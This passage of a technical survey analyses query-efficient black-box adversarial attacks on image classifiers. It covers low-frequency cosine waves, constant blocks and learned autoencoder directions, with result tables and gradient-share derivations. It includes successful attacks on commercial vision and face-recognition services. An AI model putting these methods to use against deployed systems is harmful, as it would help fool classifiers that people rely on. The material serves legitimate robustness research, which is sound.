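Part of this saving comes from making fewer queries per round rather than from the waves. The original attack makes two queries per round, one after the sideways step and one after the step towards the original image. Guo and colleagues found that their version worked better with a fixed, large sideways step, which made the first query unnecessary. The median number of rounds falls only from about 2,010 to 1,128. Their version also chooses r separately for each image by running several ratios in parallel and dropping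 the worst.

The NES experiment is cleaner because only the noise differs. The attacker draws the random directions from the low-frequency corner with r = 1/2 for every image, which leaves a quarter of the dimensions. The attacks are targeted, with a randomly chosen label and a limit of 100,000 queries.

| Targeted NES on ResNet-50 | Success | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
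| Pixel noise | 94.7% | 31,879 | 22,389 | 6.85 |
| Low-frequency noise, r = 1/2 | 98.6% | 17,558 | 12,444 | 6.92 |

The restricted attack used 45% fewer queries on average, with perturbations of almost the same length. This reduction was much smaller than the fourfold cut in dimension. AutoZOOM, an attack that searches the compressed representation of an autoencoder, needed even fewer queries (13,525 on average, with 100% success), but its perturbations were nearly four times as long.

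These NES attacks used an ℓ∞ bound of 0.03, so their final perturbations may not be strictly low-frequency. In the version by Ilyas and colleagues, each step moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the estimated gradient. Taking the sign of a sine wave produces a square wave, which has about 19% of its energy in higher harmonics. An attack that keeps this step therefore adds higher frequencies to the images it submits, even if it searches only among low-frequency waves.

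Low-frequency noise also got past two simple defences, JPEG compression at quality 75 and reducing colour values to 3 bits each. Both tend to erase small pixel-level changes before the classifier processes the image. The boundary attack with pixel noise made no progress against either defence in 30,000 queries, while the low-frequency version brought the average squared change per pixel value down to about 0.001, the threshold for success on the undefended network. Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service, where the low-frequency version replaced the top label of a dog photograph with "close-up". The change was fairly hard to notice after 1,000 queries, while the version with pixel noise hadn't found a small enough change after 8,000.

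### Separating the waves from the optimiser

Shukla and colleagues combined Fourier waves with Bayesian optimisation in their attack, and either could be responsible for its results. To separate the two effects, they added the same waves to Sign-OPT, an existing label-only attack.

Sign-OPT searches for the direction in which the boundary between the right label and a wrong one is nearest. At each step, it tests many small random changes to the current direction, typically 200, to see whether each brings the boundary closer. It then adds up the changes that do, subtracts the others, and uses the result to update the direction. A budget of 1,000 queries allows fewer than five such steps, so making each random change more useful should help. The restricted version searches only among combinations of low-frequency Fourier waves.

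The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks with 1,000 queries per image.

| Network | ℓ2 bound | Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT with Fourier waves | Bayesian optimisation with Fourier waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 13.7% | 14.0% | 20.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 24.7% | 29.3% | 37.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 43.5% | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| Inception v3 | 5 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 11.4% |
| Inception v3 | 10 | 14.3% | 15.4% | 22.7% |
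| Inception v3 | 20 | 22.8% | 34.8% | 39.9% |
| VGG16 | 5 | 19.8% | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| VGG16 | 10 | 35.8% | 42.9% | 43.5% |
| VGG16 | 20 | 60.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

At the loosest bound, the low-frequency waves alone add 10 to 12 percentage points on every network. On VGG16 they account for nearly all of the improvement over plain Sign-OPT. At a bound of 5 they add almost nothing, and most of the gain comes from Bayesian optimisation. One likely reason is that low-frequency perturbations must be larger to change the label, as the white-box test by Guo and colleagues also suggests, and a tight bound does not allow this.

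The optimiser makes a much bigger difference to the number of queries. On ResNet-50 with a bound of 20, successful Bayesian attacks took 55 queries on average, while successful Sign-OPT attacks took about 900, with or without the waves. Shukla and colleagues start with five random perturbations and choose every later one with the statistical model. Since the average is 55, most successes must come within the first hundred queries or so. Until a perturbation succeeds, the model can only be used to spread out the next ones to try, so the classifier must have been easy to fool on many images with one of the first few dozen low-frequency patterns.

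The attack uses constant blocks under an ℓ∞ bound. With the bound set to 0.05, it succeeded on 67.5% of images for ResNet-50, 44.3% for Inception v3 and 78.5% for VGG16, compared with 10.3%, 7.5% and 15.9% for plain Sign-OPT. Shukla and colleagues did not run Sign-OPT with blocks, so the effect of the blocks can't be separated from that of the optimiser.

### Adjusting one wave or many at a time

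SimBA-DCT, a 2019 follow-up by Guo and four co-authors, is a simple DCT-based attack on classifiers that return scores. At each step, it picks a low-frequency cosine wave at random, tries adding a small amount of it to the image and then subtracting it, and keeps whichever change makes the correct label less likely. Because the waves are orthogonal, the steps don't undo one another, and after T accepted steps of size ε the total perturbation has ℓ2 length ε√T.

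*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, by Li, Ji and colleagues, proposes PPBA, which changes many waves in each query. The attack lowers each wave's coefficient by 0.01, raises it by 0.01 or leaves it alone. It submits the image and keeps the new coefficients only if the loss has improved. For each coefficient, it also counts how often each of the three moves coincided with an improvement, and it chooses successful moves more often in later rounds. The search dimension, which Li and colleagues chose by experiment, is 1,500 for ResNet-50, 2,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for Inception v3.

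With an ℓ2 bound of 5 and 2,000 queries on ResNet-50, SimBA-DCT succeeded on 87.0% of images and PPBA on 84.8%. PPBA's successful attacks took fewer queries, averaging 430 against SimBA-DCT's 604. A version of PPBA that picks its low-frequency moves at random, without counts of which earlier moves worked, still reached 82.9% with an average of 540 queries. The tiled bandit attack reached 74.7% with 621. Most of PPBA's advantage in success rate over the bandit attack doesn't depend on its learning rule, since the random version gained 8.2 of the 10.1 percentage points.

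Li and colleagues also used their cosine waves in other attacks, which allows a direct comparison with blocks and with an arbitrary reduction in dimension by a random Gaussian matrix. All the figures are success rates under the same ℓ2 bound and query budget.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 52.0% | 60.7% | 26.1% |
| NES with random projection | 50.7% | 59.0% | 25.1% |
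| NES with cosine waves | 79.2% | 78.3% | 48.7% |
| Bandit without blocks | 54.1% | 62.9% | 34.0% |
| Bandit with blocks | 74.7% | 78.6% | 55.9% |
| Bandit with cosine waves | 78.3% | 79.5% | 56.8% |

The random projection didn't help NES, so reducing the dimension isn't enough. Shukla and colleagues' attack also did far worse with random vectors than with Fourier waves. Cosine waves raised NES's success rate by 18 to 27 percentage points. In the bandit attack, though, they beat blocks by only 0.9 to 3.6 points, even under an ℓ2 bound, which should favour the waves. The bandit attack with blocks also had about 7,500 free values, more than the cosine versions, so the difference in dimension may explain part of that small gap. Most of the benefit seems to come from a property that blocks and low-frequency waves share.

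To check that the reduced space still contained adversarial perturbations, Li and colleagues ran a white-box attack inside it. The attack succeeded on all the test images. On ResNet-50, its perturbations were about half as long as those of the same attack in the full space, and on the other two networks they were less than half as long. The full space also contains these shorter perturbations, so the unrestricted attack must have stopped at longer ones than necessary, and the difference in length is weak evidence about the reduced space itself.

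### Low-frequency sampling in the attacks of 2025 and 2026

Low-frequency sampling is still in use, often as a default setting. *GSBAᴷ* (2025), an attack that uses the classifier's scores, draws its noise from the DCT corner with r = 1/4. It takes this value from two earlier label-only attacks, QEBA and CGBA. Duwe and colleagues tested CGBA, but the attacks they compared also differ in their search methods, so the results don't isolate the effect of the cosine waves.

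Duwe and colleagues compared two ways of enlarging the small grid in their own attack, constant blocks and bilinear interpolation, which is smoother. Bilinear interpolation did worse, with a cumulative perturbation length about 17% higher over seven ImageNet networks. The difference was largest on VGG-16 (118,100 for bilinear against 90,308 for blocks) and small on the vision transformer (222,011 against 214,425). Fourier waves did better than blocks under the ℓ2 norm in the older test, but this was also an ℓ2 attack, so a smoother perturbation isn't always better under that norm.

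*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed waves with a learned space. It runs CGBA's search method on the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image as a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The attack decodes both the original and the altered code, then adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the original photograph. The photograph keeps its fine detail because only the difference comes from the autoencoder. Khine and colleagues report targeted perturbations on ResNet-50 six times smaller than those of earlier attacks. The attacker has to train an autoencoder first, but one trained on ImageNet also worked on photographs of places and faces.

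The most detailed recent measurements concern the starting point of the search. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, construct this starting point before the first query. They divide the image into small squares, for example of 8×8 pixels, and apply the DCT to each square, as JPEG does. For each frequency, they measure how much the coefficient varies from square to square. They then draw random coefficients with the same spread, invert the transform and keep only the sign of each pixel's change.

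The result resembles block tiling more than the image-wide waves of Guo and colleagues. In a photograph, the constant coefficient, which sets a square's average brightness, usually varies most between squares. Drawing it independently for each square shifts every pixel in that square by the same amount, and the other coefficients add some texture.

On ResNet-50, the average ℓ∞ distance from the original image to the boundary was 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise and 0.354 for a uniform change of all pixels. A plain pattern of segments with alternating signs came close, with an average of 0.108 and a median of 0.072, compared with a median of 0.069 in this direction. Liu and colleagues justify their starting direction by arguing that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in clean images. Their data support this unevenly, since the correlation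 for brightness is 0.81 on a vision transformer but only 0.03 on ResNet-50.

The rest of the attack flips the signs of groups of pixels and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. It treats each run of equal signs in the starting pattern as a unit, which leaves about 11,000 units for 8×8-pixel squares. Under an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, Liu and colleagues compared the full attack with ADBA, an earlier sign-flipping attack that starts from a uniform change:

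| Query budget | ResNet-50: ADBA | ResNet-50: Liu and colleagues | CLIP: ADBA | CLIP: Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5% | 55.0% | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 66.0% | 20.5% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 87.5% | 92.0% | 49.5% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% | 97.5% | 61.0% | 78.5% |

CLIP, a large vision transformer trained on images and text, classified photographs from a different collection, ObjectNet, so the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. On both networks, the advantage is largest when the query budget is small. These figures reflect both the new start and the new way of grouping pixels. Liu and colleagues report that replacing only the start severely lowers the success rate. On ResNet-50, a good start matters less as the budget grows, and with 5,000 queries both attacks succeeded on every image.

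## What a smaller search space gains and what it gives up

A random projection and low-frequency cosine waves both reduced the dimension of NES's search, but only the cosine waves raised its success rate. The two smaller spaces retain different shares of the loss gradient, and that share determines how quickly an attacker can find a useful direction and how large the final perturbation has to be.

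### The quality of a gradient estimate

Suppose the columns of A are orthonormal, as suitably scaled cosine waves are. The captured gradient share is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in the restricted space:

α² = ‖Aᵀg‖² / ‖g‖².

Consider the full space first. The attacker draws q random directions u₁ to u_q, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others, and measures the slope of the loss along each one. The estimate is the sum of these directions, weighted by their slopes:

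ĝ = Σ (g·uᵢ) uᵢ.

This is the projection of g onto the measured directions. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore the share of the gradient's squared length that those directions account for:

cos²(ĝ, g) = Σ (g·uᵢ)² / ‖g‖².

A complete set of d directions would account for all of it. Because the directions are random, each accounts for 1/d of it on average, so q of them account for q/d.

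In the restricted space, a complete set has only m directions, but together they account for only α² of the squared length. Each accounts for α²/m on average, so the expected squared cosine is

α²q/m.

Dividing this by q/d gives α²d/m. The restriction improves the estimate when this ratio is greater than 1, or α² > m/d, meaning that the restricted space contains a larger share of the gradient than of the dimensions. NES draws Gaussian directions that are only nearly at right angles, but the formulas are almost the same when q is far below the dimension.

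As an example, the table gives the expected squared cosine for a 224×224 colour image (d = 150,528), a restricted space with m = 2,352, and an assumed α² of 0.1.

| Directions measured | Full space | Restricted space |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.0043 |
| 640 | 0.0043 | 0.027 |
| 2,352 | 0.016 | 0.1 |
| 15,053 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 150,528 | 1 | 0.1 |

With 100 directions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 0.026 in the full space and 0.065 in the restricted one. An attacker in the full space would need 640 directions for an equally good estimate. The restriction reduces the dimension 64-fold but the number of directions needed only 6.4-fold, because the restricted space contains only a tenth of the gradient's squared length.

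After 2,352 directions the attacker has measured every slope in the restricted space, and further queries leave the squared cosine at 0.1. An estimate in the full space reaches the same value after 15,053 directions, or about 30,000 queries with two-sided differences. Practical black-box attacks use far fewer queries per step, so this limit rarely affects a single estimate.

The saving over a whole attack can be smaller than the saving per estimate, because a short step along ĝ raises the loss in proportion to the cosine, not its square. If the attacker keeps the number of queries per step fixed, the number of steps falls only by a factor of √(α²d/m), which is 2.5 in the example.

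This helps explain the NES results of Guo and colleagues, where a fourfold cut in dimension (r = 1/2) reduced queries by only 45%. With a fixed number of queries per step, a fourfold cut can at best halve the number of steps, and only if the low frequencies contain the entire gradient. The observed 1.8-fold saving corresponds to an α² of about 0.8. This estimate is rough because it ignores the attack's use of signs and the images on which the attack failed.

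### The cost in perturbation size

Restricting the search space also makes the final perturbation longer, because the attack cannot use the part of the gradient outside that space. Let M be the correct label's lead in score over a competing label, and let g now be the gradient of that lead. If the classifier is linear, the shortest perturbation that removes the lead has ℓ2 length M/‖g‖. Inside the restricted space, only the component Aᵀg contributes, so the shortest length is M/‖Aᵀg‖, which is 1/α times as long.

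Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derive this relation for any subspace and any pair of classes. When α² is 0.1, the shortest perturbation in the subspace is about 3.2 times as long as in the full space. If the norm bound lies between the two lengths, the restricted attack fails no matter how many queries it makes, while an unrestricted attack could still succeed.

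A random m-dimensional subspace captures about m/d of any gradient's squared length. The ratio α²d/m is then about 1, so restricting the search to that subspace gains nothing per query. The restriction can still save computing time, for example by shrinking the covariance matrix in CMA-ES, but it makes the perturbation about √(d/m) times as long, which is 8 times for 2,352 of 150,528 dimensions.

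Fawzi and colleagues extend the square-root rule to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat. The boundary must be flatter when m is smaller, because it takes a larger perturbation to reach it. They tested the rule on two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, with 1,000 images and a new random subspace for each. The average perturbation was at most 4% larger than predicted, even when the subspace had one hundredth of the dimensions.

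Even with this increase, the perturbation can be hard to see, because the shortest adversarial perturbations are so small. In another example, Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation entirely from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. The space had about 1/228 of the image's dimensions, so the rule predicts a 15-fold increase in length. The perturbed image looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it a pineapple.

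### How many dimensions an attack needs

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured success rates under a fixed norm bound instead of the shortest perturbation. They used projected gradient descent, a white-box attack that takes repeated small gradient steps and moves back within the norm bound whenever a step exceeds it. They confined the attack on each image to a new random subspace. Their largest experiment attacked a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images.

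For an ℓ2 bound ε, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε·√(m/d), where m is the number of dimensions the attack can use and d is the total number. Cutting the dimensions to 1/64 thus had the same effect as dividing the bound by 8. The success rate fell markedly only when the attack could use less than about 10% of the dimensions. This threshold depends on the bound as well as the network, because a larger bound makes up for a smaller space.

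For an ℓ∞ bound of ε, Godfrey and colleagues let the attack change a random subset of m of the d pixel values. Success depended on ε·m/d, so cutting the subset to 1/64 of the values had the same effect as dividing the bound by 64. With a linear score, an attacker who can change only 1/64 of the values, each by at most ε, can move the score about 1/64 as much as one who can change them all.

Constant blocks lose much less under an ℓ∞ bound. The linear formula that Godfrey and colleagues derive also applies to blocks, because copying a value into a block preserves the ℓ∞ norm. The largest possible change in the score is

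ε · Σ_blocks |Σ_(i in block) gᵢ|,

compared with ε · Σ|gᵢ| in the full space. Suppose the 64 gradient values in an 8×8-pixel block were unrelated Gaussian numbers. The absolute value of their sum would then average one eighth of the sum of their absolute values, so the attacker would need a bound 8 times as large instead of 64 times. Gradient values at neighbouring pixels tend to agree, which reduces the loss further.

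Shrinking the search space does not shrink the image. An attacker who sets a 28×28 grid of blocks is still attacking a network with 224×224 inputs and can change every one of them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) instead varies the resolution of the images themselves. On the VegSeed dataset, the mean squared error of untargeted perturbations fell about 15-fold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400, which supports the view that fooling a classifier with more inputs takes a smaller change to each one.

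Godfrey and colleagues point out that well-chosen subspaces can probably do better than random ones. Their 10% threshold would rule out most restrictions black-box attackers use, since a 28×28 grid has only 1.6% of the image's dimensions.

### Testing the prediction on low-frequency waves

Guo and colleagues tested low-frequency perturbations in a white-box setting. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation by minimising its size and a misclassification loss together. At each step they applied the cosine transform to the gradient and kept only the coefficients in the low-frequency corner. Because the attack has full access to the gradient, it doesn't depend on luck in the search, so its failures are better evidence of what the space contains than those of a black-box attack.

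| Frequency ratio r | Search dimension | Success | Mean squared error | Relative to r = 1 | Prediction for a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 100% | 0.0000278 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.0000694 | 2.5 | 64 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 | 5.8 | 256 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 | 5.6 | 1,024 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published errors and the rule of Fawzi and colleagues. Mean squared error is the squared ℓ2 length divided by d, so the ratio of two errors is also the ratio of the squared lengths. At r = 1/8, the attack succeeded on every image with about 2.5 times the error, whereas the rule predicts 64 times for a random subspace of the same size. The length implied by the average error rises from about 2.0 to 3.2.

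Under the linear approximation, a 2.5-fold increase in squared length implies an α² of about 0.4. This value is inferred from the table because Guo and colleagues did not report the captured gradient share. If it is right, a restricted gradient estimate of a given quality needs about 26 times fewer directions (0.4 × 64).

The 0.4 figure may be optimistic. An untargeted attack can choose whichever wrong label is easiest to reach, and the easiest label in the restricted space may differ from the easiest one in the full space. When it does, the restricted perturbation is shorter than it would be for the original label, even though the restricted space captures no more of the original gradient.

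The calculation also assumes that both attacks found the shortest perturbations available to them. In the white-box test on ResNet-50 that accompanied PPBA, the reduced-space attack found perturbations about half as long as the full-space attack did. The same calculation would give an α² of about 4, but α² is a share and can't exceed 1.

The figures for the smallest corners need even more care, because an error of 5.6 times the original at r = 1/32 would imply a slightly larger α² than at r = 1/16. That is impossible for the same gradient, since the smaller corner lies entirely inside the larger one. The discrepancy likely arises because the average covers only successful attacks, so it leaves out the 44% of images on which the attack failed at r = 1/32, which would have needed the longest perturbations.

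These lengths are consistent with the earlier result that Fourier waves added almost nothing to Sign-OPT under an ℓ2 bound of 5. Shukla and colleagues used a corner similar in size to r = 1/16, where the average error corresponds to a length of 4.9, almost the whole bound.

Random noise provides a separate check, because a random direction in the restricted space has an expected squared cosine of α²/m with the gradient. Noise should therefore change the most labels where α²/m is largest. Guo and colleagues added random noise of varying length to 1,000 images and compared frequency ratios. Noise with a ratio near 1/8 changed the most labels, and unrestricted pixel noise changed the fewest.

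With the α² values implied by the white-box errors, however, α²/m is larger at r = 1/16 than at r = 1/8, which would favour the smaller corner. The linear approximation correctly predicts that low-frequency noise beats pixel noise, but it seems too crude to identify the best ratio.

### The effect of direction at equal dimension

All these comparisons change the dimension and the type of perturbation at the same time. Shukla and colleagues separated the two by testing random vectors alongside sine and cosine waves, under an ℓ2 bound of 20. With the same number of free values, the attack succeeded on 64.4% of images when it used cosine waves and 33.3% when it used vectors drawn from a normal distribution.

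The successful attacks took similar numbers of queries, 54 with cosine waves and 48 with random vectors, but the random vectors succeeded on about half as many images.

Perturbations with ℓ2 lengths close to 20 are large enough for undirected noise to change some labels, which may explain why a space that should gain nothing still had a success rate of one third. In Tsuzuku and Sato's experiments, random noise with an ℓ2 length of about 15 changed 8% to 12% of predictions. Shukla and colleagues' attack could also try many perturbations on each image. The difference of 31 percentage points between the two success rates is a better measure of what the waves contribute.

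### Comparing three restricted spaces

*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies the same analysis to label-only attacks. It builds on HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), which keeps a perturbed image on the boundary between two labels. At the boundary, a small move u in a useful direction gives the target label and the opposite move gives another label, so one query reveals the sign of the slope along u. The attack adds up the moves that gave the target label, subtracts the others, and takes a step along the result. It then moves back towards the original image, using a binary search to find the boundary.

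For very small moves, the expected cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is

c · α · √(q/m),

where c is a number between 2/π and 1. Without c, the square of this expression is the α²q/m derived above. For spaces with thousands of dimensions, c is about 0.8, so the signs alone give a squared cosine about 64% as large as the exact slopes along the same directions. A label-only attacker therefore loses surprisingly little at this stage, although the binary searches cost extra queries.

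A smaller space can also make larger test moves more reliable, because the theorem's lower bound on the cosine for moves of finite size worsens as the dimension grows. In a large space, the slope along a typical direction is so small that the curvature of the score can reverse the sign of the response. If the curvature term in the bound equals 0.01, the guaranteed cosine with 9,408 dimensions is about a quarter of its value for very small moves, while with 150,528 dimensions the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

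Li and colleagues report that their restricted spaces can reach an α of 0.5 with one sixteenth of the dimensions. The resulting α² of 0.25 is four times the share in a random space of the same size. They say that this raises the expected cosine with 100 queries from about 0.02 to around 0.06. Their formula gives only about 0.04, because a fourfold gain in the squared cosine doubles the cosine.

This α² is also lower than the 0.4 inferred from the white-box attack, even though the space is four times as large. The two values come from different networks (ResNet-18 for this α², ResNet-50 for the 0.4), and QEBA takes its gradients at images on the decision boundary. Even so, the reported α² is better evidence about gradient estimation than a number inferred from perturbation lengths.

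QEBA comes in three versions, each with 9,408 dimensions:

- QEBA-S enlarges a 56×56 grid for each colour channel by bilinear interpolation.
- QEBA-F uses the low-frequency cosine corner with r = 1/4.
- QEBA-I uses principal components, the directions that account for most of the variation in a collection of gradients.

An attacker can construct the first two without any data. For the third, Li and colleagues needed gradients from networks they had full access to. They averaged the gradients of five such surrogate models for each of 280,000 ImageNet images, then extracted the components. At 4 bytes per number, the averaged gradients would take up about 170 gigabytes, so they had to process them row by row and use an approximate algorithm.

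Li and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet images. An attack started from a photograph with the target label and counted as successful once the mean squared error from the original image fell below a threshold.

| Error threshold | Queries | HSJA, full space | QEBA-S, resized grid | QEBA-F, cosine waves | QEBA-I, principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
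| 0.001 | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 2% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

The resized grid and the cosine waves never differ by more than two images out of 50. Both beat the full-space attack at every budget shown, as do the principal components. But the principal components did no better overall than the two fixed spaces, despite the extra data. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 gradients may be too few to find the best components in a 150,528-dimensional space. Another possible reason is that gradients aren't sparse in principal components, as found earlier, so a few thousand components may not capture most of a new image's gradient.

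Tests on two commercial face-recognition services produced different rankings. After about 6,100 queries to Face++, the mean squared error was 0.0026 with cosine waves, 0.0082 with principal components, 0.0122 with the resized grid and 0.0144 without a restriction. After about 6,400 queries to Microsoft Azure, principal components had the lowest error, 0.0026, compared with 0.0040 for cosine waves. Each test used only one pair of images, so both rankings are weak evidence.

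The ceiling on α² applies differently to QEBA than to an attack that starts with no perturbation. QEBA starts from a photograph with the target label, which differs from the original image at all frequencies, so the first perturbation lies outside the restricted space. The binary searches shrink this initial difference, while the restricted steps add only combinations of the chosen directions. The final perturbation is therefore a scaled-down copy of the initial difference plus a perturbation from the restricted space.

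### Learning the space from another network

Principal components are linear, but a learned map can also be nonlinear. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder on gradients. Khine and colleagues (2026) also use an autoencoder in their attack, but train it to reconstruct photographs.

Liu and colleagues begin with a proof that adversarial perturbations are "low-rank". A classifier with C classes outputs C scores, and the gradient of any loss at a given image is a linear combination of the gradients of those scores. These gradients therefore lie in a space of at most C dimensions, or 1,000 for ImageNet. But that space depends on the image and the network's weights, so a black-box attacker can't construct it. The proof also doesn't show that different images share a small space, which an attacker with a fixed set of directions needs.

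Their measurements use "low-rank" in another sense. They treat each colour channel of a perturbation as a matrix and break it down into simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. Keeping only the strongest 20% of these patterns raised the median ℓ2 length of Carlini–Wagner perturbations from 2.27 to just 2.44. For a 224×224 channel, 20% means about 45 patterns, which take roughly 18,000 free numbers to describe, or 36% as many as the full channel. Because the patterns come from a perturbation that the attack has already found, the result shows that finished perturbations are compressible, but not where an attacker should search.

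The attack doesn't depend on the proof. Liu and colleagues compute gradients on up to 9,000 images with DenseNet-121, a publicly available network that differs from their targets. Their autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct both these gradients and copies weighted by attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the network's prediction. To attack a target, they decode random short codes into full-size directions and use these in an existing black-box attack. Because the decoder is nonlinear, the directions don't form a linear subspace, and α² describes the method only loosely.

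The table gives the median ℓ2 length of untargeted perturbations, with attribution maps from a method called Grad-CAM.

| Attack and target | Original attack | With learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| HSJA, vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| HSJA, EfficientNet, ImageNet | 2.05 | 1.40 |
| Sign-OPT, vision transformer, ImageNet | 5.57 | 1.71 |
| Sign-OPT, EfficientNet, ImageNet | 5.32 | 2.46 |
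| Bandit attack, ImageNet | 10.55 | 4.00 |
| HSJA, ResNet-50, bird species | 2.64 | 0.82 |
| HSJA, ResNet-34, car models | 2.94 | 2.51 |

The learned directions helped in every case, but by very different amounts. On the bird classifier, HSJA needed about 10,000 queries to reduce accuracy to 66% under an ℓ2 bound of 2, while the version with learned directions needed fewer than 1,000. On the car classifier, the learned directions made perturbations only 15% shorter. Most of these tests used 100 images.

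Learned directions helped even when the training images were unrelated to the classifier's task. For a bird classifier trained from scratch, HSJA's median perturbation had a length of 1.81. Directions learned from general ImageNet photographs reduced it to about 0.6, and directions learned from celebrity faces to about 0.75. Training on only 1,000 ImageNet images gave a median of 0.72. Because gradients on faces help an attacker find perturbations for birds, the autoencoder must be learning something fairly general about gradients. Part of this could be that neighbouring values are similar, which blocks and low-frequency waves use without any training.

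The original bandit attack in this comparison already used constant blocks, and the learned directions still reduced its median length from 10.55 to 4.00. The original HSJA and Sign-OPT attacks searched the full space, and Liu and colleagues did not test resized grids or cosine waves, so their results don't show how much the training improves on a fixed restriction for those two attacks. They also compared the autoencoder with 9,024 principal components from the same 9,000 images. The components performed about as well as the unrestricted attack and far worse than the autoencoder. But with about as many components as images, the analysis could discard hardly any of the noise in the gradients. QEBA's components came from 280,000 images and clearly beat the unrestricted attack, so the poor result here may be due to the small sample.

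An attacker who has a surrogate network can also use it more directly, by taking its gradient for the image under attack as a first guess. A learned space would therefore need to beat both this attack and the fixed restrictions.

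## Why image classifiers respond to coarse and smooth noise

Restricting an attack to a smaller space saves queries only if that space holds a larger share of the gradient than of the input dimensions. A simple test is to draw one random perturbation from the space, add it to many images and count how many predicted labels change. The test involves no optimisation, so the result doesn't depend on the search algorithm.

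### Random noise without a search

Meunier and colleagues divided ImageNet images into equal square blocks and changed each block by +ε or −ε, with equal probability. They drew one pattern per image and checked whether the network still gave the right label. They repeated this with different numbers of blocks, four values of ε (0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1) and three networks (Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16).

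Apart from clipping, every pixel value changes by exactly ε at every block size, so the ℓ2 norm stays the same too. The experiment therefore varies only how coarse the noise is.

Meunier and colleagues show the success rates in a plot rather than a table, and describe the rate at ε = 0.05 as quite high. One of their optimised attacks gives a rough idea of that rate, because it begins with nearly the same random blocks and half of its successes on Inception v3 took 20 queries or fewer.

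The best number of blocks was the same for all three networks and all four values of ε, which surprised Meunier and colleagues. For ε, the linear approximation predicts it. Let Gⱼ be the sum of the gradient values in block j, and let sⱼ be the block's random sign. The noise changes the loss by

ε · Σ sⱼGⱼ,

and the typical size of this change is

ε · √(Σ Gⱼ²) = ε · b · α · ‖g‖,

where b is the side of a block in pixels and α² is the captured gradient share. Pixel noise typically changes the loss by ε‖g‖, so blocks do better by a factor of bα. Wider blocks increase b but usually reduce α, and the best size is the one with the largest product. Since ε doesn't appear in bα, the same size wins at every noise level.

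The networks agree only if their gradients vary over similar distances, which this formula doesn't guarantee. Inception v3 takes 299×299 images, so for the same number of blocks, each block is a third wider in pixels than on the other two networks. This suggests that the best block size depends more on the scale of the objects in the picture than on the filters, whose size is fixed in pixels. But the evidence is weak, because a broad peak could easily hide a one-third difference in block width.

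Inception v3 was more robust than ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Meunier and colleagues suggest that its parallel filters of different sizes weaken the effect of the blocks, since some sizes may be less sensitive to them. However, full-space NES, which doesn't use blocks, failed about twice as often on Inception v3 as on the other two models, so this robustness probably isn't specific to block noise.

Guo and colleagues ran the corresponding test with cosine waves and found that a frequency ratio r near 1/8 worked best and pixel noise worst. They compared the ratios by the area under the curve of success against ℓ2 length, for lengths up to 20. At r = 1/8, half a cycle of the highest-frequency wave covers about 8 pixels.

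### Mapping the sensitivity to single waves

Noise from a low-frequency corner mixes hundreds of waves. A Fourier sensitivity map shows the effect of each wave separately. To make the map, the experimenter adds one wave at a time to the images, always with the same norm, and records how often the network's prediction changes or is wrong.

Tsuzuku and Sato made such maps for four ImageNet networks with an ℓ∞ bound of 20/255. The networks were sensitive to low and middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones. Changing a single pixel, even from black to white, had almost no effect. Their universal attack used the single wave that worked best on average in these maps. At 20/255 it changed 62% to 76% of the predictions, while random noise changed 15% to 20%. One wave worked on all four networks, so they share at least some of their weak directions.

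The sensitive frequencies form broad regions, which Tsuzuku and Sato attribute to the filters' small size. They trained layers of 3×3 filters to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave, and the layers also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency. This helps a black-box attacker, who can search a whole region without knowing which wave in it is the most damaging.

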